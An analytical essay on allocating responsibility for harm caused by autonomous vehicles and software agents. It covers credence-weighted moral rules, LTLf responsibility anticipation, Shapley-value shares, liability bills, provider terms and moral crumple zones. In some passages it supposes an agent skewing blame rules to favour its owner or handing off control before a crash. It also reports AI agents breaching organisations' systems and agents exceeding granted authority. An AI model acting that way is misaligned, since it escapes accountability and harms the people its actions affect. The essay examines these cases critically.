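The recommendation also depends on how someone counts the rules. Suppose a lawyer points out that the role rule has two versions. In one, the turning driver must always give way, and in the other, only if the oncoming vehicle is within the speed limit. Each version gets a credence of 0.3. The motorcycle was not speeding, so both versions still assign responsibility as (1, 0), but the equal split is now the most likely single rule and the recommendation changes to (½, ½). Adding the credences of rules that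 agree solves the problem here, but not if one version gives (1, 0) and the other (0.95, 0.05). Averaging is less sensitive to this, because splitting a rule into versions that give the same shares leaves the average unchanged.

All these methods need credences, and it is unclear where an agent would get them. Surveys measure public opinion and past court decisions show what courts do, but neither directly measures how likely a moral rule is to be right. The agent should at least test a range of credences. If it can only place its credence in the role rule between 0.45 and 0.75, following the more likely rule gives no stable answer, because the choice changes at 0.5.

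### Letting the stakeholders argue

The agent could avoid numerical credences by comparing arguments. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2023), by Beishui Liao, Pere Pardo and colleagues, describes a component that advises an autonomous system when the moral views of its stakeholders, such as the manufacturer, users and legal authorities, conflict. The advisor represents each stakeholder's norms and builds arguments from them. Its designers meant it to recommend actions, but it could also help choose a responsibility rule.

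The agent first checks how the existing arguments affect one another. Suppose the car's manufacturer argues for splitting responsibility equally because either side could have stopped, while the road authority argues for the role rule because the car had to give way. If the authority also has an argument that defeats the manufacturer's, and nothing defeats that argument, the role rule prevails.

If the conflict remains, the advisor combines the stakeholders' norms to build arguments that no stakeholder could have made alone. The motorcyclist's insurer may hold that nobody should pay for a danger they had no warning of. Under the manufacturer's standards, a turn without a signal may count as no warning to other road users. If the car did not signal, the two norms together support an argument against the equal split.

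If both methods fail, the advisor falls back on rules that decide which stakeholder takes priority in the context. For example, the road authority might have priority in dividing a repair bill, and the manufacturer's engineers in deciding what to fix in the software.

This approach selects one of the proposed rules instead of a compromise that nobody supports, and it produces reasons for the choice. But the result depends on who counts as a stakeholder, and a party with no representative contributes no arguments. A manufacturer can also write norms that protect its own interests. The final step requires an existing ranking of the stakeholders, and they may disagree about that ranking. If they have not agreed on one, the agent should report the conflict as unresolved.

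### Reporting the result and referring cases

A useful report on the U-turn would give the shares (car 1, motorcycle 0) and state that the car was turning, that either side could have stopped, and that the agent applied the duty to give way. It would also state that the main alternative, an equal split, would have moved half the bill to the motorcyclist. If the agent averaged the shares, it should also report the two original assignments, because a reader could mistake (0.8, 0.2) for a finding that the motorcyclist was 20% at fault.

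The reasons in the report also have to be the ones that produced the result, which is difficult to ensure with a language model. Zheng and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to read the failing step from small models' internal activations, and compared its results with the models' own answers. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers did so in at most 14.3%. This shows that a model's answer can leave out relevant information the model contains. It doesn't show that the model used that information when it answered, because the probe learned from labelled examples. A rule-based advisor is easier to check because a reader can follow each argument.

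The agent should refer a case to people in at least four situations:

- The evidence does not reliably identify who did what.
- No rule survives the discarding step.
- The recommendation changes within the plausible range of credences or assumptions about badness.
- The stakeholders' arguments remain in conflict.

The U-turn qualifies on the figures above, because each assumption about badness favoured a different division. An agent that referred every such case might not save people much work. The Who&When experts spent about 84 hours on 184 logs, or roughly 27 minutes per log, and were still unsure about many of them. If reviewers have only a minute per case, they will probably approve whatever the agent recommends, and may then take the blame for it.

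### Working out responsibility before acting

So far the agent has been judging a crash that already happened. It can also ask in advance what a plan might make it responsible for. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* shows how to compute this in LTLf, a logic for describing finite sequences of events, with operators such as "next", "eventually" and "until". It defines three forms of responsibility:

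- *Active*: the agent's strategy guarantees an outcome that was avoidable.
- *Passive*: the outcome occurs, but another strategy would have prevented it against the same strategy of the environment.
- *Inexcusable passive*: the same is true, and the other strategy also avoids the outcome in every case where the chosen one does.

An agent *anticipates* passive responsibility if the environment could behave in at least one way that would make the agent responsible. The paper's example is a robot looking after a plant that may also get rain. Suppose the plant needs watering exactly once that day.

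| Robot's plan | Dry day | Rain only in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| water in the morning | success | too much water |
| never water | no water | success |
| water in the morning and evening | too much water | too much water |

If the robot waters in the morning and it rains in the evening, the robot is passively responsible, because leaving the plant alone would have worked. It has an excuse, though, since never watering would have failed on a dry day. The robot would have no excuse for watering twice, because that fails whatever the weather, while never watering sometimes succeeds.

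The paper proves that a plan carries no risk of inexcusable responsibility exactly when it is a *best-effort* strategy, meaning that no other plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. Such a plan always exists, so the agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. In the example of the two vehicles heading for each other, both possible swerves are best-effort, so neither vehicle would be inexcusably responsible for the crash.

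The answer depends on which environment behaviours the agent considers possible, not on how likely they are. If the description allows a very remote chance that braking will cause a crash that driving on would avoid, driving on may count as best-effort even when it is reckless. Checking for inexcusable responsibility is also slow in the worst case, taking time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the description. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds four billion at *n* = 5.

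*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* adds probabilities and rewards. Two vehicles approach a snowy junction and will certainly crash if neither brakes. If they brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. For each group of vehicles, the method holds the group's actions fixed and finds the lowest crash probability the others could achieve. The Shapley value then divides the avoidable part of the risk between the vehicles. The first row of the table below comes from the paper, and the other rows apply the same definition.

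| Who brakes | Probability of a crash | Responsibility (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0.64, 0.24 |
| only the first | 0.2 | 0, 0.08 |
| only the second | 0.6 | 0.48, 0 |
| both | 0.12 | 0, 0 |

When neither brakes, the shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that both would have slid into the junction anyway. Niu and colleagues' rescaling would change the shares to about 0.73 and 0.27, which hides this unavoidable risk.

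Each vehicle then chooses the strategy with the highest value of

*utility* = expected payoff − *λ* × responsibility

where *λ* sets how much responsibility matters compared with payoffs such as a shorter journey. The paper looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither vehicle could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Its own numerical example is unreliable, because the formulas there assign no responsibility to either vehicle when neither brakes, contradicting the 0.64 and 0.24 above.

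A simpler calculation, which leaves out the damage from a crash, shows the trade-off. Suppose each vehicle gains 1 by not braking. With *λ* = 5, the first vehicle's penalty for not braking is at least 5 × 0.48 = 2.4, so it brakes. Once the first vehicle brakes, the second vehicle's penalty for not braking is only 5 × 0.08 = 0.4, so it drives on, and they crash with probability 0.2. The second vehicle brakes only if *λ* is above 12.5, and its braking reduces the probability of a crash to 0.12. Whoever sets *λ* therefore decides how much risk the vehicles may impose to save time.

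The method also assigns less responsibility to a vehicle with unreliable brakes. When neither vehicle brakes, the second vehicle's responsibility is 0.24, but it would be 0.60 if its brakes always worked. An owner could therefore reduce the vehicle's responsibility by neglecting maintenance, unless the model also includes the earlier decision not to repair the brakes.

An agent that anticipates responsibility and also chooses the rule has a conflict of interest. If the software in the turning car were dividing the bill, it could save its owner half the cost by lowering its credence in the role rule from 0.6 to 0.49. An agent trained to keep its responsibility low could learn to favour lenient rules, or to hand control to a passenger just before a crash. Having someone other than the agent fix the rules, the credences and *λ* before the event would remove much of this incentive.

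## Who has the authority to choose the rule

If an agent should not choose the rule that assigns its responsibility, someone else must. In the autumn of 2026, two US senators and a large AI provider tried to set conflicting rules for harm done by software agents. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both developers and operators liable when their agents hack something. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an unnamed major provider updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

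### What the bill would change

The bill follows the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar intrusions by Anthropic's models at three other organisations. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Dickinson Wright explains that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

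MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill with separate liability rules for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill. It had not become law by 9 November, the date of Dickinson Wright's article.

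Under Hawley's bill, a developer's liability would depend on what it knew and whether its safeguards were reasonable. This is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, although his case for the bill sounds like strict liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". If an agent crashed a hospital's emergency room, Hawley's own example, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill's liability rule.

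It is also unclear whether an operator's liability would depend on its own recklessness or the agent's. In MeriTalk's description of the bill, the agent causes the damage recklessly, but Hawley wrote in a newspaper article that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". If the agent's recklessness is enough, a firm that supervised it carefully could still be liable, and courts would have to decide what it means for software to be reckless. That firm would not be liable if the law required the firm itself to be reckless.

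Other bills would set different rules. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin (Office of Senator Josh Hawley), would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports on a draft from a House Democrat that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

### What a contract can move

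Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* show how a provider can allocate responsibility by contract. The customer must judge whether the AI's outputs suit its purpose, including whether a person should review them, and is responsible for all activity under its account. With some exceptions, neither side is liable to the other for more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or for losses such as lost profits. According to Reworked, all major providers of AI to businesses disclaim warranties of accuracy and exclude liability for such losses, and they typically cap liability at 12 months' fees.

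Suppose a firm pays a provider $50,000 a year for an agent, and the agent crashes a hospital's systems at a cost of $2 million. The hospital never agreed to the provider's terms. Astris Law, an Australian firm, explains that a vendor's terms bind the vendor and its customer, but not the customer's customers or a regulator. The hospital can therefore sue whichever company the law makes liable. If it recovers the full amount from the firm, the firm can get at most $50,000 back from the provider and must bear at least $1.95 million itself.

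If the hospital sues the provider instead, the provider may try to pass the cost on to its customer. Anthropic's terms require customers to cover claims about data they supplied or about use that broke certain rules, and the cap does not apply to this obligation. But customers do not have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. Under that wording, a developer that broke the new Act could not make its customer cover the resulting claim.

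The bill and the contract therefore conflict less directly than the two announcements suggest. The bill determines who answers to victims and prosecutors, and the contract determines which company bears the cost afterwards. A contract clause cannot transfer a prison sentence, but it can weaken the bill's effect on developers, because a developer whose customers end up paying has less reason to spend money on safeguards.

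Legislatures can also set rules that the parties cannot change by contract. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have enacted. One provision lets customers reverse certain mistaken transactions made through an automated agent, even if their contract makes them responsible for every mistake.

A contract's authority comes from consent, but customers have little choice if all the large providers offer similar terms. Loyal Agents surveyed four consumer AI products and found that the terms of all four implicitly left the risk with the user. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. A business may accept such terms only because it prefers them to having no AI service, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it thinks they are fair.

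The providers' position is not unreasonable in itself, though. US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. The law already tends to place responsibility first on the business that deployed the system, which also decides which passwords to give an agent and what to ask it to do.

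### Making responsibilities fit together

*Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems* (Stahl, 2023) describes the people, organisations and machines involved in AI as an "ecosystem" with a dense network of responsibilities, and argues against naming a single responsible party. In Stahl's example, a developer who writes software to detect financial fraud may be best placed to notice that it treats some groups unfairly. The employer is responsible for working conditions that let the developer do the job, and a regulator sets requirements for the industry. If the employer's deadline leaves no time for the tests that the regulator requires, the developer cannot meet both demands.

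Stahl calls looking after the whole network *meta-responsibility*. It leaves existing duties in place and is meant to ensure that someone is answerable for what the system does. He gives three conditions for it. The network needs clear boundaries in time, technology and geography. Its members need the technical, ethical, legal and social knowledge to do their parts, and a way to keep that knowledge current. The network also needs governance that can adapt to new technology and new evidence.

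Self-driving cars in the UK come close to meeting the first condition, because the law covers one country and authorises particular vehicles. Software agents do not, since the recent incidents that Dickinson Wright describes involve an Australian government website, two US agencies and the United Nations. Knowledge is also patchy. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier systems can do and how well their safeguards work.

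The third condition shows the limits of Stahl's account as a guide to authority: it describes a well-run network but doesn't specify who may rewrite its rules. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, much faster than Congress can pass a law. This makes its contract more adaptable than legislation, but it doesn't give Anthropic a better claim to decide how a hospital should recover its losses.

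He also asks, without answering, whether the network needs a responsible subject of its own. He doubts that the network could be one in the traditional sense, because the usual requirements include awareness, rationality and the power to bring about change. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (Rigley, 2022) summarises a similar argument by Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs about development teams. Heinrichs thinks the people who build an AI system are too loosely connected to be a single party that can answer for it, because they share only their involvement with the machine, and they join, leave and change jobs.

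A government could appoint someone to look after the network, such as a regulator with a duty to find conflicts between rules, instead of treating the network as a subject. This would give complainants someone to approach, but everyone else might stop looking for conflicts.

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven's idea of *meta-task responsibility* gives more people a share of the work. Meta-task responsibility is a person's duty to make sure that the conditions exist for meeting their other duties. The operator of the crewless ship had the task of steering clear of other vessels, and the meta-task of checking before the voyage that there would be some way to do this if the link failed. An operator who accepted the job without asking about a backup might be responsible for that omission, even though they could do nothing once the link was down.

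Van den Hoven's duty has a definite holder, unlike Stahl's, but it may not cover conflicts between other people's duties. Suppose the ship's manufacturer assumes that an operator can take over within ten seconds, while the communications provider promises only to restore a lost link within a minute. Each company may be able to do its own job well. Unless somebody's job includes comparing the two figures, nobody has failed in a meta-task by overlooking the conflict. Stahl's higher level is useful for making such comparisons.

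### Who answers for the choice of rule

Suppose Congress passes the Hawley–Murphy bill and it punishes the wrong companies. If Congress is responsible for this mistake, some rule must make it responsible, and someone must have had the authority to choose that rule. If they chose badly, holding them responsible would require another rule, and someone with the authority to choose it. The recursive method for closing responsibility gaps cannot stop this regress, because it applies one fixed test at every order without settling who may choose that test.

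The regress doesn't stop courts from assigning responsibility, because a lower authority can act before the one above it has been justified. A judge can apply a statute without first explaining why Congress may legislate, because officials already accept that it may, as Hart's account of secondary rules would predict. The consequences also differ by level. A company that breaks the rule pays damages, while a legislator who voted for a bad rule owes the public an explanation and may lose an election, and voters don't need a theory of liability for hacking to hold that legislator to account.

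This explains how the chain ends in practice, but not whether it ends in the right place, since officials can accept an authority that chooses badly. Their acceptance also usually stops at the border. If an agent running in California damages a computer in Australia, courts in both places may have a claim to decide the case. Countries have rules for choosing which law governs a cross-border accident, but those rules can differ, and no shared legislature ranks them. Anthropic's terms select Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Californian law for everyone else. Those terms settle which law applies between Anthropic and its customers, but not which law applies to a third party's claim for damage.

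### Choosing the rule that clears you

A provider that writes its own terms makes rules for disputes in which it will be a party. Hawley raised a similar worry about AI companies that want a role in drafting regulation, telling the hearing "No to them writing the regulations". A company that can drop a rule whenever it likes has much the same power. Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because companies could simply stop being morally bound.

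One answer is to choose the rule before anyone knows how a particular accident will turn out. This works well for two drivers, because either might be making a U-turn or riding a motorcycle next time and so has reason to want a rule that is fair to both. It works less well for an AI provider, which knows it will be the developer and almost never the hospital using the system. Choosing early stops the provider from adjusting the rule to the facts of a case, but the rule can still favour developers as a group.

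Another answer is to impose duties of loyalty. A June 2026 draft of the AI AGENT Act, a separate bill from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), covers "custodial user agents" that act for people online. The draft would prohibit such an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, and would require it to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for the user. These duties would make it harder for an agent to favour the company that built it.

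They would not protect the other side, because a loyal agent in the turning car would still argue for the equal split, which favours its owner. Human lawyers are also loyal to one side, which is why neither side's lawyer decides the case. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user. If the agents for the car and the motorcycle settled on a split, it might be unclear whether their owners had to honour it. The records may be the most useful part of the proposal, since a neutral person could use them to check how each agent had argued.

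A rule-writer's self-interest is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. If a customer switches off an agent's safeguards and tells it to break into a competitor's network, the customer should pay, even if the provider wrote that rule. AI companies know more than anyone else about what their agents can do, so a legislature that refused to hear from them would be less informed. Companies can give evidence without choosing the rule. One test of a clause is whether its author would accept it with the roles reversed. A provider that makes customers answer for every unpredictable act of its software should be willing to answer for a supplier's software that misbehaves in its own offices.

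### Responsibility without control

Whoever chooses the rule can place responsibility on someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this problem. The person held responsible protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to the automation doing most of the flying, lost control. They made serious mistakes, but explaining the crash only by pilot error leaves out the design and training decisions that made those mistakes more likely.

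Contracts can also hold people responsible for actions they did not authorise. PromptArmor, a company that sells security tools, quotes terms from the bank Chase that make customers responsible for an AI agent's errors even when the agent "exceeds the authority you gave" it. The customer did choose to use the agent, so whether this is unfair depends on what else the customer could have done. Someone who gave an untested agent full access to a bank account had an obvious alternative, but a customer whose agent found a way around a spending limit may not have had one.

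Requiring human oversight can help if the human can actually intervene. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) describes a change to Anthropic's usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, that requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people's rights and wellbeing. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* adds that the overseer must have the authority to review and change the AI's recommendations. That is better than making someone responsible for watching a system they cannot overrule. But Painter told the Senate hearing that agents are now often too fast and numerous for humans to supervise in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

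Defenders of these arrangements can argue that the nearest person is often the last one able to stop the harm, and that holding them responsible gives them a reason to pay attention. This is a good argument when that person has the time and information to act. When they don't, whoever sets the rule should either give them more control or place the responsibility elsewhere. It is fairer to give employers the duty to provide that control, because many employees cannot afford to refuse a job with too little of it, even though van den Hoven's duty might suggest that they should.

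Lack of control matters most when the penalty is prison, because insurance can cover a business's damages but not an executive's sentence. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". That would put the burden on executives rather than on the operator, who bears it in a crumple zone. An executive doesn't directly control what an individual agent does, but may decide how much the company spends on safeguards and whether to deploy a risky model. Punishing executives for those decisions is easier to defend than punishing them for their position alone.

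### Five layers of human choices

In 2026, Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, published a proposal for tracing responsibility through the decisions behind an AI system, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. Hilbert separates these decisions into five layers. At each layer, he asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. The question of harm includes whether a reasonable alternative could have reduced the danger.

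The table applies the layers to the attack on Hugging Face and to the invented hospital case.

| Layer | Attack on Hugging Face | Firm's agent crashes a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| objective: what the system should optimise | OpenAI | developer |
| training and alignment | OpenAI | developer |
| deployment: purpose, permissions and safeguards | OpenAI | developer and firm |
| user's instructions | OpenAI staff running the test | firm's employee |
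| monitoring and repair after deployment | OpenAI | developer and firm |

In the first case, every layer leads to OpenAI. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but Hilbert thinks that being unable to predict every output does not remove responsibility for known kinds of failure. The remaining questions are therefore what OpenAI could have foreseen and what else it could have done. In the hospital case, the layers divide between two companies and an employee, and the third question is the hard one. Hilbert says that courts should answer it using the applicable legal rules, and that his method cannot calculate exact percentages of fault.

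Hilbert's framework mostly improves how investigators describe the facts to which a rule applies. It identifies decisions they might otherwise miss, such as the choice of what to reward in training. It is not neutral between rules, though, because strict liability would need only the part of his second question that concerns causation.

Hilbert also identifies four obstacles to enforcement. Supply chains make it hard to separate each company's contribution, and much of the evidence is inside opaque systems. Systems also change after release, and litigation can take years while the systems keep operating. For the evidence problem, he suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show that it took adequate care. This seems reasonable when the company holds test records that the victim cannot access.

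For supply chains, he points to the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one party may have to pay the whole bill when nobody can divide the harm. Under a similar rule, the hospital could collect its $2 million from either company without proving how much each had contributed. The two companies would then argue over their shares, and the provider's liability cap could leave most of the cost with the firm. A legislature that wanted a different result would also have to limit how far the contract could shift the cost.

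None of the five layers covers the choice of the liability rule. One could extend the third layer to include the provider's terms, because they affect who monitors the agent. If a provider makes customers responsible for detecting faults that only the provider can see, the decision to write that clause may contribute to harm, and Hilbert's questions would apply to it as they do to a decision about permissions or training data.

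### Whether naming someone is enough

Heinrichs has a more basic objection to all these efforts: according to Rigley's summary, he thinks assigning responsibility contributes nothing to solving ethical problems in AI. The word "responsibility" covers accountability, liability, praise and blame, which raise different questions. In the basic sense, being responsible means having to justify what one did. A machine can at best give the causes of its output, and no single person can justify everything done by a system that many people built. Heinrichs concludes that ethicists should use the narrower terms from the start instead of the general one.

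Much of Heinrichs's argument is compatible with assigning responsibility carefully. He suggests that a data scientist might be accountable for a bias in the system but not for its entire output, which already assigns responsibility in a precise sense for a limited occurrence. His argument counts against rules that make one person responsible for everything in every sense, but not against asking who should have checked the data for bias.

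Rigley objects that Heinrichs is too dismissive of future AI. If systems come to truly author their own actions, there may be cases in which no human should be accountable, and sharing accountability among the people who built them would not help. Whether that happens depends partly on what authoring an action requires. For Heinrichs, it requires attitudes such as beliefs and desires, so greater independence from human instructions would not be enough on its own.

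There is a stronger reason to think that assignment leaves moral questions open. Even if everyone agrees that the developer must pay for the hospital crash, they still have to decide whether a hospital should connect its emergency room to an agent that nobody can supervise in detail, and what risk to patients would justify doing so. Hawley expects liability to make companies more careful, and it may well do so where they can foresee the harm and afford to pay for it. But companies pay damages only after patients have gone without treatment. Knowing who would pay does not tell a hospital manager how often the agent fails or what happens when it does, and the manager needs to know both to decide whether to install it.
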